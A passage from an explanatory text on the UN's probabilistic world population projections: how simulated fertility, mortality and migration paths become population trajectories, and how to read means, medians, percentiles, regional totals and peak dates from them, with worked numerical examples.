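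Raftery and colleagues name this work as one of the foundations of the UN's method. It suits countries with a long series of good data. Such methods need death rates by age for at least three decades, according to *Mortality and life expectancy forecast for (comparatively) high mortality countries*, and many developing countries don't have them. The UN's models need less data because they work with life expectancy and the TFR directly and fill gaps in one country's record with data from others. This assumes that countries now early in the transition will stay within the range seen so far in countries that went through it before them.

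Except for the extension for HIV, the UN's models use only past demographic rates. The Global Burden of Disease study instead forecasts fertility from women's education, access to contraception, child mortality and population density, as *Anticipating Continued Global Fertility Decline via Neural Forecasting* (2026) describes. *Human population dynamics as a Bayesian inverse transport problem* (2026) replaces the fixed curves for fertility and mortality with neural networks, which are flexible functions whose shape comes from the data. It places them inside the equation for an ageing population, so that every sampled path still accounts for each birth and death.

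## How paths of rates become paths of population

The paths simulated so far give only fertility rates, life expectancies and numbers of migrants. To turn them into populations, the UN runs the cohort-component method 2,000 times for each country, once for each numbered set of paths. For example, population trajectory 17 is calculated from fertility path 17, the two life expectancy paths numbered 17 and migration path 17.

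### Pairing the paths

Pairing requires the same number of paths for each component. If a component has too many, the UN's free software, bayesPop, keeps paths at equal intervals, according to its manual page *predict.pop*. To get 2,000 life expectancy paths from 10,000, it would keep every fifth one. If a component has too few, the program draws repeatedly from those available.

The UN simulates fertility and life expectancy separately, then pairs their paths at random. It therefore assumes that, within a country, an unusually fast fall in fertility does not change the chance of an unusually fast rise in life expectancy.

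Women's and men's paths can't be paired at random in this way, because each male path is a female path minus a simulated gap. *Stochastic population forecasts based on conditional expert opinions* tests the effect of linking the sexes in a forecast for Italy. It first treats women's and men's mortality and migration as independent, then sets a correlation of 0.8 between the sexes. This widens the interval for total population in 2050 from 12.9 million to 15.7 million people, because errors for women and men offset each other less often.

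### From one figure to a rate for every age

The cohort-component method needs a birth rate for women of each age and a death rate for each age and sex. Many sets of rates could produce the same TFR or life expectancy, so the program needs a rule for choosing one.

For births, it multiplies the TFR by the share $p_a$ of fertility that falls at each age:

$$f_a = \text{TFR} \times p_a, \qquad \sum_a p_a = 1$$

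If the TFR on path 17 is 2.0 in some year and 5 per cent of fertility falls at age 30, women aged 30 have an average of 0.1 births each that year. If path 18 has a TFR of 1.6 and the same share, they have 0.08.

The shares change over time, mostly towards later childbearing. Ševčíková, Li and colleagues (2016), in *Age-Specific Mortality and Fertility Rates for Probabilistic Population Projections*, proposed mixing two preliminary projections. One, $p^{\text{II}}$, continues the country's own recent trend. The other, $p^{\text{I}}$, moves towards a global pattern, which in the 2024 edition is the average of 22 low-fertility countries or areas where the mean age at childbearing is between 30 and 32, such as France, Japan and Sweden. The mix is

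$$\operatorname{logit} p_a(t) = \tau_t \operatorname{logit} p_a^{\text{I}}(t) + (1-\tau_t)\operatorname{logit} p_a^{\text{II}}(t)$$

where $\operatorname{logit} p = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, a transformation that keeps every share between 0 and 1. The program then rescales the shares so that they add up to 1. The weight $\tau_t$ rises from 0 at the start to 1 in the year when the country reaches the global pattern. That year differs between paths. It usually comes when the TFR, having passed through its low point at the end of the fertility transition, has recovered to the country's long-run level. The UN's first official probabilistic projections, in 2014, had used the same age pattern on every path for a country.

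For deaths, Ševčíková and colleagues start from a model that Ronald Lee and Lawrence Carter published in 1992:

$$\ln m_x(t) = a_x + b_x\,k(t)$$

Here $m_x(t)$ is the death rate at age $x$ in year $t$, and $a_x$ is the logarithm of a baseline rate for that age. The index $k(t)$ is a single number for the overall level of mortality, and $b_x$ determines how strongly the rate at age $x$ responds to it. Suppose the baseline rate is 0.02 at age 70 and 0.0001 at age 10, with $b_{70}$ = 0.010 and $b_{10}$ = 0.015. If $k$ falls from 0 to −40, the rate at age 70 falls by a third, to 0.0134, and the rate at age 10 falls by 45 per cent.

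The program uses bisection, a form of trial and error, to find the value of $k$ that gives the life expectancy on the path. Suppose female life expectancy on path 17 is 85 years in 2050. If $k$ = −40 implies a life expectancy of 84 and $k$ = −60 implies 86, the right value lies in between, so the program tries −50. It keeps halving the interval until $k$ implies a life expectancy of 85.

Ševčíková and colleagues use the same $b_x$ for women and men, which helps prevent men's death rates from falling below women's without good reason. Once life expectancy passes 80, they also gradually shift $b_x$ so that death rates fall more slowly among the young and faster among the old. The UN Population Division uses a version of this method for 25 countries with good data on deaths by age. It applies typical patterns of mortality decline to 204 others and uses standard tables for the remaining eight.

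These conversions add no randomness, so the TFR and life expectancy paths fully determine the rates at every age. Ševčíková and colleagues acknowledge that this leaves out some uncertainty, particularly about the future mean age at childbearing. If women have two children each but have them five years later, generations follow one another more slowly, and the population in 2100 will be different even though the TFR is the same. Wiśniowski and Raymer (2025), in *Multiregional Population Forecasting*, avoid the problem by forecasting the rates at each age directly, with correlations across ages, sexes, regions and years. They applied their model to Australia, but many countries don't have data detailed enough for it.

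To assign ages to migrants, the 2024 edition splits each year's net migration into immigrants and emigrants, then spreads each group over ages with a standard curve that peaks among young adults. A net gain of 20,000 people might consist of 60,000 arrivals and 40,000 departures. If arrivals peak at age 25 and departures at 35, the country can gain people in their twenties while losing people in their thirties. Applying a single age pattern to the net figure would instead give a gain at every age.

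### Running and storing one trajectory

The program uses these rates to move the population forward 77 times, as in a deterministic projection. All of a country's runs use the same ratio of boys to girls at birth.

Small differences in rates build up. In the first year, women aged 30 in the invented country of 10 million have 9,995 children on path 17, at 0.1 births each, and 7,996 on path 18, at 0.08. About half of the 2,000 missing children would have been girls, so 30 years later path 18 has roughly 1,000 fewer potential mothers aged 30 from this one group.

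The program can store births, deaths and rates for every trajectory as well as the population tables, which more than doubles the data per country (Ševčíková and Raftery 2013, *bayesPop*). The UN also calculates its other indicators separately for each trajectory. For example, to get life expectancy for both sexes combined in a trajectory, it adds women's deaths to men's and women's years lived to men's, then calculates death rates and life expectancy from the totals.

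The program projects each country separately, so any connection between the projections for Togo and Ghana must already be in the input paths with the same number. For migration, balancing provides this connection. For fertility, the UN correlates the random noise of different countries, which matters little for Togo or Ghana alone but a good deal for West Africa.

### Adding countries before taking percentiles

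For a region or the world, the UN adds up the countries' populations within each of the 2,000 trajectories and only then calculates percentiles. Adding the countries' published percentiles gives a different answer, as a set of just five trajectories shows:

| Trajectory | Country A | Country B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88 | 109 | 197 |
| 2 | 95 | 97 | 192 |
| 3 | 100 | 112 | 212 |
| 4 | 106 | 90 | 196 |
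| 5 | 111 | 92 | 203 |

The highest value is 111 for A and 112 for B, which add up to 223. But A reaches its maximum on trajectory 5 and B on trajectory 3, and no trajectory has a total above 212. (Means are an exception: both countries average 100 and the total averages 200.)

The size of the error depends on the correlation. Let two countries each have a normally distributed population with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 10. The 90th percentile of a normal distribution is 1.28 standard deviations above the mean, so it is 112.8 for each country. Adding the two gives 225.6. The standard deviation of the total, however, is

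$$\text{SD}(A+B) = \sqrt{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 + 2\rho\,\sigma_A\sigma_B}$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between the two populations:

| Correlation | SD of the total | 90th percentile of the total | Chance of exceeding 225.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14.1 | 218.1 | 3.5% |
| 0.5 | 17.3 | 222.2 | 6.9% |
| 1 | 20.0 | 225.6 | 10% |

Adding the two countries' percentiles is correct only if the correlation is 1, so that both countries always reach their high values together. At any lower correlation, a high value in one country sometimes coincides with an ordinary or low one in the other.

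With more countries, even a weak correlation has a large effect. For $N$ such countries, each with standard deviation $\sigma$ and with correlation $\rho$ between every pair, the standard deviation of the total is $\sigma\sqrt{N(1+(N-1)\rho)}$. With 100 independent countries, the 90th percentile of the total lies 128 above the mean of 10,000. A correlation of only 0.1 raises this margin to 423. Adding up the 100 countries' separate 90th percentiles would give a margin of 1,282.

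The trajectory numbers matter for the same reason. Shuffling the rows of Country B's table would leave that country's percentiles unchanged but destroy its correlation with Country A, which would change the percentiles of the total. An analyst who wants an interval for a group for which the UN doesn't publish one, such as a trade bloc, needs the countries' full trajectories in their original order. The current manual, *Package {bayesPop}* (Sevcikova, Raftery and Buettner, 2026), describes a function that adds up the trajectories for any group of countries.

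The same function can instead treat the whole region as one large country with its own TFR and life expectancy. Ševčíková and Raftery found that the resulting intervals were often too wide when the countries' demographic histories were not well aligned.

### Correlated fertility

Adding trajectories in the right order helps only if the correlation between countries is realistic. The first version of the UN's fertility model drew each country's noise independently. Fosdick and Raftery (2012), in *Regional Probabilistic Fertility Forecasting by Modeling Between-Country Correlations*, tested how well this worked for regions by fitting the model to data up to 1990 and projecting the average TFR of the UN's 22 regions for four five-year periods up to 2010. The 80 per cent intervals contained only 68 per cent of the outcomes, although the intervals for single countries had been about right. The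 projection errors for countries in the same region had evidently tended to be in the same direction.

Fosdick and Raftery could not simply measure the correlation for each pair of countries. About 200 countries make nearly 20,000 pairs, and each pair had at most 11 five-year periods of data. They looked instead for lasting features of a pair that predict its correlation, and chose three: a shared border, a common coloniser after 1945, and membership of the same UN region. The correlation between the noise in countries $i$ and $j$ is then

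$$\rho_{ij} = \beta_0 + \beta_1\,\text{border}_{ij} + \beta_2\,\text{coloniser}_{ij} + \beta_3\,\text{region}_{ij}$$

where each feature counts as 1 if the pair has it and 0 if not. Correlations were higher when both countries had low fertility, so there are two sets of coefficients:

| | Any pair | Shared border | Common coloniser | Same region |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both TFRs below 5 | 0.11 | +0.26 | +0.05 | +0.09 |
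| At least one TFR of 5 or more | 0.05 | +0.06 | 0 | +0.02 |

Two neighbours in the same region, with TFRs below 5 and no common coloniser, have a correlation of 0.11 + 0.26 + 0.09 = 0.46. To draw noise for them, the computer can take two independent standard normal numbers $z_1$ and $z_2$ and calculate

$$\varepsilon_A = \sigma_A z_1, \qquad \varepsilon_B = \sigma_B\left(\rho z_1 + \sqrt{1-\rho^2}\,z_2\right)$$

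Suppose both standard deviations are 0.1 and the draws are $z_1$ = 1.5 and $z_2$ = −0.5. Country A's TFR is then 0.15 above its expected value. The correlation moves country B's TFR from 0.05 below its expected value to 0.02 above it. Over many draws, B's noise still has a standard deviation of 0.1, so the method leaves each country's distribution unchanged.

When a projection covers more than two countries, correlations that are possible for each pair may be impossible together. For example, if countries A and B have a correlation of 0.9, and so do B and C, then A and C cannot be uncorrelated. When the formula produces such a combination, Fosdick and Raftery replace the table of correlations with a nearby one that is possible.

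The correlated noise brought the regional intervals closer to their stated probabilities:

| Stated probability | Outcomes inside, independent noise | Outcomes inside, correlated noise |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 68% | 75% |
| 90% | 78% | 84% |
| 95% | 89% | 94% |

The 80 per cent intervals were still somewhat too narrow. For 2000–2005 they contained only 64 per cent of the regional outcomes. The test was also easier than a real forecast, because Fosdick and Raftery had estimated the correlation coefficients from data up to 2010, including the years they were predicting.

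How much a region's interval widens depends on how its population is divided among countries. Once all its countries have completed the fertility transition, the variance of the regional TFR is

$$\operatorname{Var}\Big(\sum_i p_i f_i\Big) = s^2\Big(\sum_i p_i^2 + 2\sum_{i<j} p_i p_j\,\rho_{ij}\Big)$$

where $p_i$ is now country $i$'s share of the region's women and $s$ is the standard deviation of the noise in one country. Only the second sum depends on correlation. In Northern America one country has 90 per cent of the women. With a correlation of 0.46, the bracket is 0.82 + 0.08 = 0.90 instead of 0.82, an increase of 10 per cent. If the two countries had equal shares, the increase would be 46 per cent. In Eastern Africa, where the largest of 15 countries has only 22 per cent of the women, the variance triples and the interval becomes about 74 per cent wider. But this applies to the distant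 future. In the test up to 2010, the region's intervals hardly changed, because most of its countries still had TFRs above 5.

Other measurements give correlations of similar size. Fosdick and Raftery cite an average of 0.33 that Nico Keilman and Dinh Quang Pham found among 18 European countries. IIASA's correlation of 0.7 between the fertility of whole regions is much higher. Correlations are higher between regions than between countries because noise specific to one country partly cancels out in a regional average, but this explains only part of the difference. For two regions of ten equally large countries each, with TFRs below 5 and no shared borders or colonisers, Fosdick and Raftery's coefficients give a correlation of 0.20 between countries in the same region and 0.11 between countries in different regions. The correlation between the regional averages is then 0.11/(0.1 + 0.9 × 0.20),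 or about 0.39. The noise in different regions therefore offsets more in the UN's method than in IIASA's, which by itself makes the UN's world interval narrower.

The UN Population Division adds no such correlation for life expectancy, because it considers the mortality models adequate without it. Within countries, though, regional fertility rates are more strongly correlated than the fertility model can produce. *Probabilistic projection of subnational total fertility rates* tested several methods on regions of 47 countries. Treating each region like a separate country gave too little correlation, even with extra correlation added to the noise. The best method multiplied each national path by a regional factor that changes slowly over time, so all regions share the ups and downs of the national path.

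### Ratios

The old-age dependency ratio is the number of people aged 65 and over per 100 people of working age, here 20 to 64. It too has to be calculated on each trajectory, since its two parts don't rise and fall together. Everyone who will be 65 or older at the start of 2075 was born before 2010, so future fertility can change only the number of workers. Longer lives add mostly to the older group. Five invented trajectories for 2075, with populations in millions, show what goes wrong otherwise:

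| Trajectory | Aged 20–64 | Aged 65 and over | Ratio per 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0 | 2.0 | 40 |
| 2 | 4.0 | 2.2 | 55 |
| 3 | 6.0 | 2.1 | 35 |
| 4 | 4.5 | 1.8 | 40 |
| 5 | 5.5 | 2.4 | 44 |

Across the five trajectories, the ratio ranges from 35 to 55. Dividing the highest number of older people by the highest number of workers gives 40, and dividing the lowest by the lowest gives 45, so the "high" ratio is below the "low" one and the range is far too narrow. Dividing the highest number of older people by the lowest number of workers gives 60, which occurs on no trajectory. Dividing the average number of older people, 2.1 million, by the average number of workers, 5.0 million, gives 42.0, which is also not the average of the five ratios, 42.7.

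In bayesPop, a user can type a ratio as a formula, such as the population of Germany divided by that of France. The program divides trajectory 1 by trajectory 1, trajectory 2 by trajectory 2 and so on, then calculates percentiles from the results. For the dependency ratio of a whole region, it has to add up the older people and the working-age people of all the countries on each trajectory before dividing, because averaging the countries' ratios would give Luxembourg as much weight as Germany.

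## Reading the set at one date: means, medians, percentiles and probabilities

To see what a trajectory set implies for a single year, take that year's column of the table and sort the values from lowest to highest. Twenty values are enough to show how this works. Suppose these are the simulated populations of an invented country in 2100, in millions:

5.9, 6.8, 7.4, 7.9, 8.4, 8.9, 9.3, 9.8, 10.2, 10.7, 11.2, 11.7, 12.3, 12.9, 13.6, 14.4, 15.3, 16.5, 18.2, 21.6

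The median has half the values on each side. Here it lies between the tenth and eleventh values, 10.7 and 11.2 million, and is usually taken as their midpoint, 10.95 million. The 80 per cent interval leaves out the lowest two values and the highest two. The other 16 run from 7.4 to 16.5 million.

The probability of passing a threshold is the share of values beyond it:

$$P(Y > c) \approx \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\{y^{(i)} > c\}$$

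where the term in the sum is 1 if trajectory $i$ is above the threshold $c$ and 0 if it is not. If the country has 10 million people today, 12 of the 20 values are higher, so the probability that it will have more people in 2100 than now is 60 per cent. The probability of more than 15 million is 4 in 20, or 20 per cent.

With 2,000 trajectories, the median lies between the 1,000th and the 1,001st value. The 80 per cent interval runs from the 10th to the 90th percentile, leaving out 200 values at each end, and the 95 per cent interval runs from the 2.5th to the 97.5th, leaving out 50 at each end. Twenty trajectories are too few for a 95 per cent interval, because 2.5 per cent of 20 is half a trajectory.

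Other ranges also contain 80 per cent of the values. In the example, the range from 5.9 to 14.4 million contains 16 of the 20 and is shorter, at 8.5 million against 9.1 million, but it leaves out only high values. An interval with equal tails is easier to use because each end can be interpreted on its own, with one chance in ten of a value below the lower end and one in ten of a value above the upper end.

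### A skewed distribution

The values in the example are closer together at the bottom than at the top, as they often are in long-range population projections. In the 2014 projection for Burkina Faso, the 80 per cent interval for 2100 is 41 to 126 million, which extends 34 million below the median of 75 million and 51 million above it.

The range is much closer to symmetric in ratios. Its lower end is the median divided by 1.8, and its upper end is the median multiplied by 1.7. Population growth compounds, so raising or lowering the growth rate by the same amount multiplies or divides the final population by a similar factor. Multiplying 75 million by 1.7 adds more people than dividing it by 1.7 removes.

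Projected fertility was skewed as well. Alkema and colleagues give a median TFR for Burkina Faso of 2.1 in 2095–2100, with an 80 per cent interval from 1.5 to 3.0. The country's TFR had been 6.1 in 2005–2010, and on some trajectories it fell slowly enough to remain well above 2.1 at the end of the century.

These percentiles also give some threshold probabilities. The median was five times the population of 2010, so there was an even chance that the population would at least quintuple. The chance that it would pass 126 million was 10 per cent. For a threshold in between, such as 100 million, the published figures show only that the probability is between 10 and 50 per cent. A smooth curve through the three figures suggests about one in four, but finding the model's probability requires the trajectories.

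### Mean and median

The mean is the sum of the values divided by their number. For the 20 populations above, it is 11.65 million, and only nine of them exceed it. It is higher than the median of 10.95 million because the highest values pull it up. If the highest value were 41.6 million instead of 21.6 million, the mean would rise by 1 million, but the median and the 80 per cent interval would stay the same.

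For Burkina Faso in 2100, the mean from the same smooth curve is a little above 80 million. The same set of trajectories could therefore give a central figure of either 75 million or 80 million, depending on how the figure will be used.

The population is as likely to be above the median as below it. The median is also the forecast with the smallest average error, if the error is the distance between forecast and outcome. If a forecast is below the median, more than half of the values are above it, so raising it slightly brings it closer to most of them and reduces the average distance. Raising it further no longer helps once it reaches the median.

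The mean gives the smallest average squared error, a measure that counts large misses more heavily. It is also the right figure for any cost proportional to population. If a fund will pay 100 dollars for each inhabitant in 2100, its average payment over the simulated futures is 100 dollars times the mean population. A fund that budgeted for the median would have too little on average.

### The UN's change of central value

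Until recently, the UN used medians for its central projection. The 2019 projection corresponded to the median of several thousand trajectories, according to the UN Population Division's *WPP2019 Methodology*. *World Population Prospects 2022* describes a medium scenario that also used medians, in this case the median paths of fertility and life expectancy. In the 2024 edition, the UN switched to means for both and chose the median for net migration.

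The UN's methodology report for 2024 doesn't explain the switch in its preface, which lists other new methods, or in its chapter on projections. The UN Population Division's release note on differences between the two editions, *World Population Prospect 2024* (2024), covers population estimates for 2023.

The closest thing to a reason for using means is a remark from 2022 about the mean age at childbearing. The UN Population Division already preferred means for this one indicator, because they produced a smoother trend line than medians for most countries. The same may well be true of fertility and life expectancy. The median of a random sample from a normal distribution varies about 25 per cent more between samples than the mean does, so a line of yearly medians will tend to be less smooth.

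Means have another advantage, which the UN does not mention. On every path, male life expectancy is female life expectancy minus the gap between them, and the same is always true of their means but not always of their medians. For example, if three paths have female life expectancies of 84, 86 and 91 years and gaps of 3, 5 and 4 years, male life expectancies are 81, 81 and 87. The mean for women is 87 and the mean gap is 4, which gives 83, the mean for men. The median for women is 86 and the median gap is also 4, which gives 82, but the median for men is 81.

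The 2024 methodology report is inconsistent about men's life expectancy. The UN Population Division writes that it used the median of the male paths as the standard mortality projection, but the chart that follows, for China, shows the mean as the central line, and the report's definition of the medium scenario uses means for mortality. The reference to the median is probably left over from an earlier edition.

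The switch makes it harder to compare editions. In a distribution like the one for Burkina Faso's TFR in 2095–2100, the mean would be about 0.1 children higher than the median. If the central TFR for a distant year rose by 0.1 between the 2022 and 2024 editions in such a country, the switch alone could account for it. The UN's online tables for 2024 include both the mean and the median of the TFR, so readers can compare the medians from the two editions.

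### The median of migration

The UN may have chosen the median for migration because extreme paths affect it less than they affect the mean. The 2024 edition caps yearly net migration into six Gulf states, including the United Arab Emirates (1,135,000 people) and Saudi Arabia (543,000). A cap that affects only paths in the upper half leaves the median unchanged but lowers the mean, which would then depend on where UN staff had set the cap.

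For some countries, however, UN staff also replaced the model's long-run median with a target when that median seemed too far from what they expected. The UN Population Division lists these targets for 32 countries or areas, including a yearly loss of 0.8 migrants per 1,000 inhabitants for Mexico from 2024 and 1.0 for Nepal from 2028.

The UN multiplies every path by the same factor to bring the median to its target. Suppose the model gives a median of −1.6 per 1,000 and an 80 per cent interval from −6.0 to +2.0, and the target is −0.8. The factor is 0.5, so the new interval runs from −3.0 to +1.0. The UN's judgement about the median has therefore also halved the width of the interval, without any new evidence about how variable the country's migration is.

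### A projection from average inputs

The UN calculates the medium scenario by averaging the inputs and then running the cohort-component method once. The result generally differs from the average of the 2,000 simulated populations.

Suppose a population of 100 will grow at a constant rate for 75 years, and the rate is equally likely to be −0.5, 0.5 or 1.5 per cent a year. With continuous compounding, the population at the end is $100\,e^{75r}$, where $r$ is the growth rate as a fraction:

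| Yearly growth rate | Population after 75 years |
|---|---|
| −0.5% | 68.7 |
| 0.5% | 145.5 |
| 1.5% | 308.0 |
| Mean of the three outcomes | 174.1 |
| Outcome at the mean rate of 0.5% | 145.5 |

The mean outcome is 20 per cent higher than the outcome at the mean rate. Compared with the middle case, the fast rate adds 162.5 people and the slow rate removes only 76.8. This is an instance of Jensen's inequality, which for compound growth over $T$ years reads

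$$E\left[e^{rT}\right] \;\geq\; e^{E[r]\,T}$$

with equality only if the growth rate is certain.

The difference grows quickly with time. For the same three rates, it is 2 per cent after 25 years and 8.5 per cent after 50. It is also larger when deviations in growth last longer. If a population's growth rate varied by the same amount but independently from year to year, the mean after 75 years would be only about a quarter of one per cent above the outcome at the mean rate. Differences between the UN's fertility paths last much longer than a year.

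In the example, the outcome at the mean rate is also the median outcome. That is because the three rates are symmetric, so their mean is also their median, and a higher rate always gives a larger population. If the fast rate is 1.8 per cent instead of 1.5, the fast outcome is 385.7, the mean rate is 0.6 per cent, and the three possible central values are all different:

| Central value | Population after 75 years |
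|---|---|
| Median of the outcomes | 145.5 |
| Outcome at the mean rate | 156.8 |
| Mean of the outcomes | 200.0 |

The UN's medium scenario is like the middle row. It uses mean fertility, mean life expectancy and median migration, so the population it produces need not be either the mean or the median of the 2,000 simulated populations. In a country where future fertility has a skewed distribution like Burkina Faso's, the resulting population probably lies between the two. The 80 and 95 per cent intervals come directly from the simulated populations, so a chart that shows the medium scenario inside these intervals combines the results of two different calculations.

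The 2014 projections did not have this mismatch. Alkema and colleagues describe the point projection for each year as the median of the simulated outcomes, so the central line and the intervals came from the same sorted values.

### Adding up countries

A UN user who adds up the mean populations of several countries gets the mean of the total. If $a_i$ and $b_i$ are the populations of two countries on trajectory $i$, then

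$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(a_i+b_i) \;=\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}a_i \;+\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}b_i$$

Both sides of the equation contain the same numbers in a different order. The equation holds whatever the correlation between the countries, so it would still hold if someone shuffled one country's trajectories.

The median depends on which value is in the middle, and that can change when countries are combined. Suppose two countries each have the three equally likely outcomes of the first growth example, 68.7, 145.5 and 308.0, and their growth rates are independent. There are nine equally likely totals:

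137.5, 214.2, 214.2, 291.0, 376.7, 376.7, 453.5, 453.5, 616.0

The median total is 376.7, but the two countries' medians add up to 291.0. The mean total is 348.2, exactly twice each country's mean.

At least one country has its high outcome in five of the nine combinations, and in all five the total is well above 291.0. With 100 such countries, nearly every simulated world would contain some with rapid growth. The distribution of the total would be almost symmetric, with a median close to its mean of about 17,400. Adding up the countries' medians would give 14,550, which is 16 per cent too low. As with other percentiles, the error disappears if the countries always have their high and low outcomes together.

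For migration, the same property of medians creates extra work for the UN. Because balanced net migration adds up to zero on every trajectory, the countries' means also add up to zero, but their medians need not. Here are three invented countries, with net migration in thousands:

| | Country A | Country B | Country C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trajectory 1 | +10 | −5 | −5 | 0 |
| Trajectory 2 | +20 | −30 | +10 | 0 |
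| Trajectory 3 | +90 | −40 | −50 | 0 |
| Mean | +40 | −25 | −15 | 0 |
| Median | +20 | −30 | −5 | −15 |

If the UN used these medians in the medium scenario, 15,000 people would leave one country without arriving in another. The UN Population Division therefore balances the country medians again before using them. If the three countries have equal populations, each gets a third of the missing 15,000, and their net migration becomes +25,000, −25,000 and zero. The total is now zero, but none of the three figures is still the country's median. Means would not need this second balancing, but they depend more on extreme paths.

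### Simulation error

A second run of the same model would give 2,000 different trajectories and slightly different results. This simulation error arises because a computer draws a limited number of paths. If the true probability of an event under the model is $p$, the share of $N$ independent trajectories in which it happens has a standard error of

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p\,(1-p)}{N}}$$

For a probability of 0.8 and 2,000 trajectories, the standard error is √(0.16/2,000), or about 0.009. A result of 80 per cent therefore has a margin of about 1.8 percentage points either way, at 95 per cent confidence. With 2,000 trajectories, the standard error is largest at $p$ = 0.5, where it is about 0.011. A forecaster needs four times as many trajectories to halve the standard error.

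Simulation error is small compared with the effect of new data and methods. The UN Population Division put the probability that world population growth would end this century at around 30 per cent in its 2013 projections and 80 per cent in those of 2024. With 2,000 trajectories, the standard errors of these estimates are about 1 and 0.9 percentage points, while the estimates differ by 50 points. Running a million trajectories in 2013 would have reduced the standard error but not this difference.

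The error is larger for the ends of an interval than for its centre. Each tail of a 95 per cent interval contains only 50 of the 2,000 trajectories. The number of trajectories beyond the model's true 97.5th percentile will itself vary between runs, typically by about seven, so the value at the cut-off moves too. For a normally distributed population with a standard deviation of 2 million, the standard errors are:

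| Figure read from 2,000 trajectories | Standard error, in people |
|---|---|
| Mean | 45,000 |
| Median | 56,000 |
| 90th percentile | 76,000 |
| 97.5th percentile | 119,000 |

The error in the 97.5th percentile is 6 per cent of the standard deviation, which hardly matters for a range nearly 8 million wide. It matters more in a skewed distribution, where the highest trajectories are further apart and the last digits of a published upper limit depend mostly on which trajectories the computer happened to draw.

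Very small probabilities are the least reliable. The UN Population Division considers 24 countries that had fewer than 1.4 children per woman in 2024 and whose populations had already peaked. It puts the probability of their returning to at least 2.1 children per woman within 30 years at 0.1 per cent. In a single country's set, 0.1 per cent is two trajectories out of 2,000, and another run could easily produce none or four. Pooling the 24 countries would give about 48 trajectories out of 48,000, which is a firmer basis, though less firm than 48 independent cases because the countries' fertility is correlated. Such a recovery is very unlikely under the model, but a difference between 0.1 and 0.2 per cent for one country would mean little. An event that happens on none of the 2,000 trajectories may still be possible under the model, since an event with a probability of 0.15 per cent has about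 one chance in twenty of not appearing.

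## Reading whole paths: peaks, turning points and changes over time

Sorting one column of the trajectory table gives the percentiles for one year. Finding peaks, turning points and growth requires the rows, because each depends on one trajectory's values at several dates.

### Percentile lines

To draw a percentile line, a forecaster calculates the same percentile in every column and joins the results. The trajectory in the middle in 2040 is usually not the one in the middle in 2060, so the line passes from one trajectory to another. Three invented paths over three dates show how different it can be from all of them:

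| | Date 1 | Date 2 | Date 3 | Highest value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Path 1 | 11 | 9 | 8 | 11 |
| Path 2 | 9 | 11 | 9 | 11 |
| Path 3 | 8 | 9 | 11 | 11 |
| Median line | 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 |

Every path reaches 11, but the median line is flat at 9. Someone who saw only the median line would think the population stays constant, which happens on none of the paths. The mean line runs 9.3, 9.7, 9.3, so it does peak, but at a much lower level than any path.

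The slope of the median line can also be misleading, because the median can fall while most paths rise. Suppose that, of three paths, one rises from 8 to 8.5 between two dates, another from 9 to 9.5, and the third falls from 11 to 7. The median then falls from 9 to 8.5.

Percentile lines are also smoother than trajectories. Perez-Diaz, Loach and colleagues (2025) explain in *Foundation Model Forecasts* that short-term ups and downs largely cancel out when a forecaster summarises each date separately. For the hypothetical country whose TFR starts at 1.3 and tends towards 1.6, with a persistence of 0.9 and yearly noise of 0.1, the median line rises every year, by 0.03 at first and then by less and less. But the TFR falls in the first year on 38 per cent of the paths, and it rises ten years in a row on fewer than 1 per cent. In their charts for Egypt, Raftery and colleagues draw one typical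 trajectory in grey beside the median and the intervals.

The outer lines are even less like real futures. Once the spread of this country's TFR has levelled off, the 90th percentile line is about 0.29 children above the median. If fertility followed that line for 50 years, its average would also be 0.29 above the median, and only about 1 per cent of paths have a 50-year average that high. A planner who uses the 90th percentile line as a "one in ten" case for total births over the period is therefore planning for a much rarer outcome.

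### Whether, when and how high a population peaks

To find the probability of a peak, work along each row first and count afterwards. For each trajectory, find the highest value and the year in which it occurs, $t^*_i$. The probability of a peak before 2100 is then the share of trajectories whose highest value comes before that year:

$$P(\text{peak before } 2100) \approx \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\{t^*_i < 2100\}$$

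A trajectory that is at its highest in 2100 has not peaked within the projection. It might peak a year later or go on growing for a century. In the example with three paths, if the projection ends at date 3, two of the three have peaked, so the probability of a peak within the projection is 67 per cent.

The same pass through the rows gives a list of peak years and a list of peak sizes, each with its own median and interval. The median peak size cannot be lower than the highest point of the median line, because half the trajectories are on or above the line at that date, and each of those has a peak at least that high. The two are equal only in special cases, such as when all trajectories peak in the same year.

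The UN's 80 per cent chance that world population will peak this century corresponds to about 1,600 of its 2,000 trajectories. The UN Population Division says the peak is likely to come between the mid-2060s and 2100, the last year of the projection. Since a fifth of the trajectories have not peaked by then, the 90th percentile of the peak year lies beyond 2100 and cannot be read from the set. The medium scenario has a single peak year, 2084, according to Our World in Data (2024).

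A fuller distribution of peak dates is available for the projections of 2001. IIASA published the share of the 2,000 simulated world paths that had peaked by three dates, which gives:

| Peak of world population | Share of paths |
|---|---|
| Before 2050 | 22% |
| 2050 to 2074 | 34% |
| 2075 to 2099 | 30% |
| Not before 2100 | 14% |

The median peak year is around 2070, but more than a third of the paths peak before 2050 or not at all before 2100.

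Peak dates vary so much because population changes very little around a peak. In the UN's medium scenario, the world population in 2100 is only about 1 per cent below its maximum. If the yearly growth rate is falling by 0.01 percentage points a year as the peak approaches, a path with growth 0.1 points higher peaks ten years later. The peak date of a central line is also unstable from one edition to the next for the same reason. Our World in Data notes that the UN's 2019 edition projected a world population of 10.9 billion in 2100 that was still growing, while the 2022 edition projected a peak in 2086.

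The date of the peak also depends on fertility decades earlier. Cassidy and Goldstein (2024), in *The Formal Demography of Peak Population*, calculate that a population typically begins to decline 35 to 40 years after its fertility reaches replacement level. World population would therefore peak around 2065 to 2070 on a path where fertility reaches that level in 2030, and around 2085 to 2090 on a path where it does so in 2050.

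A forecast from August 2026 puts the peak earlier than the UN's likely range. The economist Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and a co-author expect world fertility to fall below replacement in 2026 and population to peak at 9 billion in 2056, according to the Chinese news outlet 红星新闻 (*新研究：2026年全球生育率或首次跌破更替水平，人口峰值将提前至2056年*, 2026). This 30-year gap is somewhat shorter than Cassidy and Goldstein's typical lag. A single date, such as 2056 or the UN's 2084, does not show how much earlier or later the peak might come.

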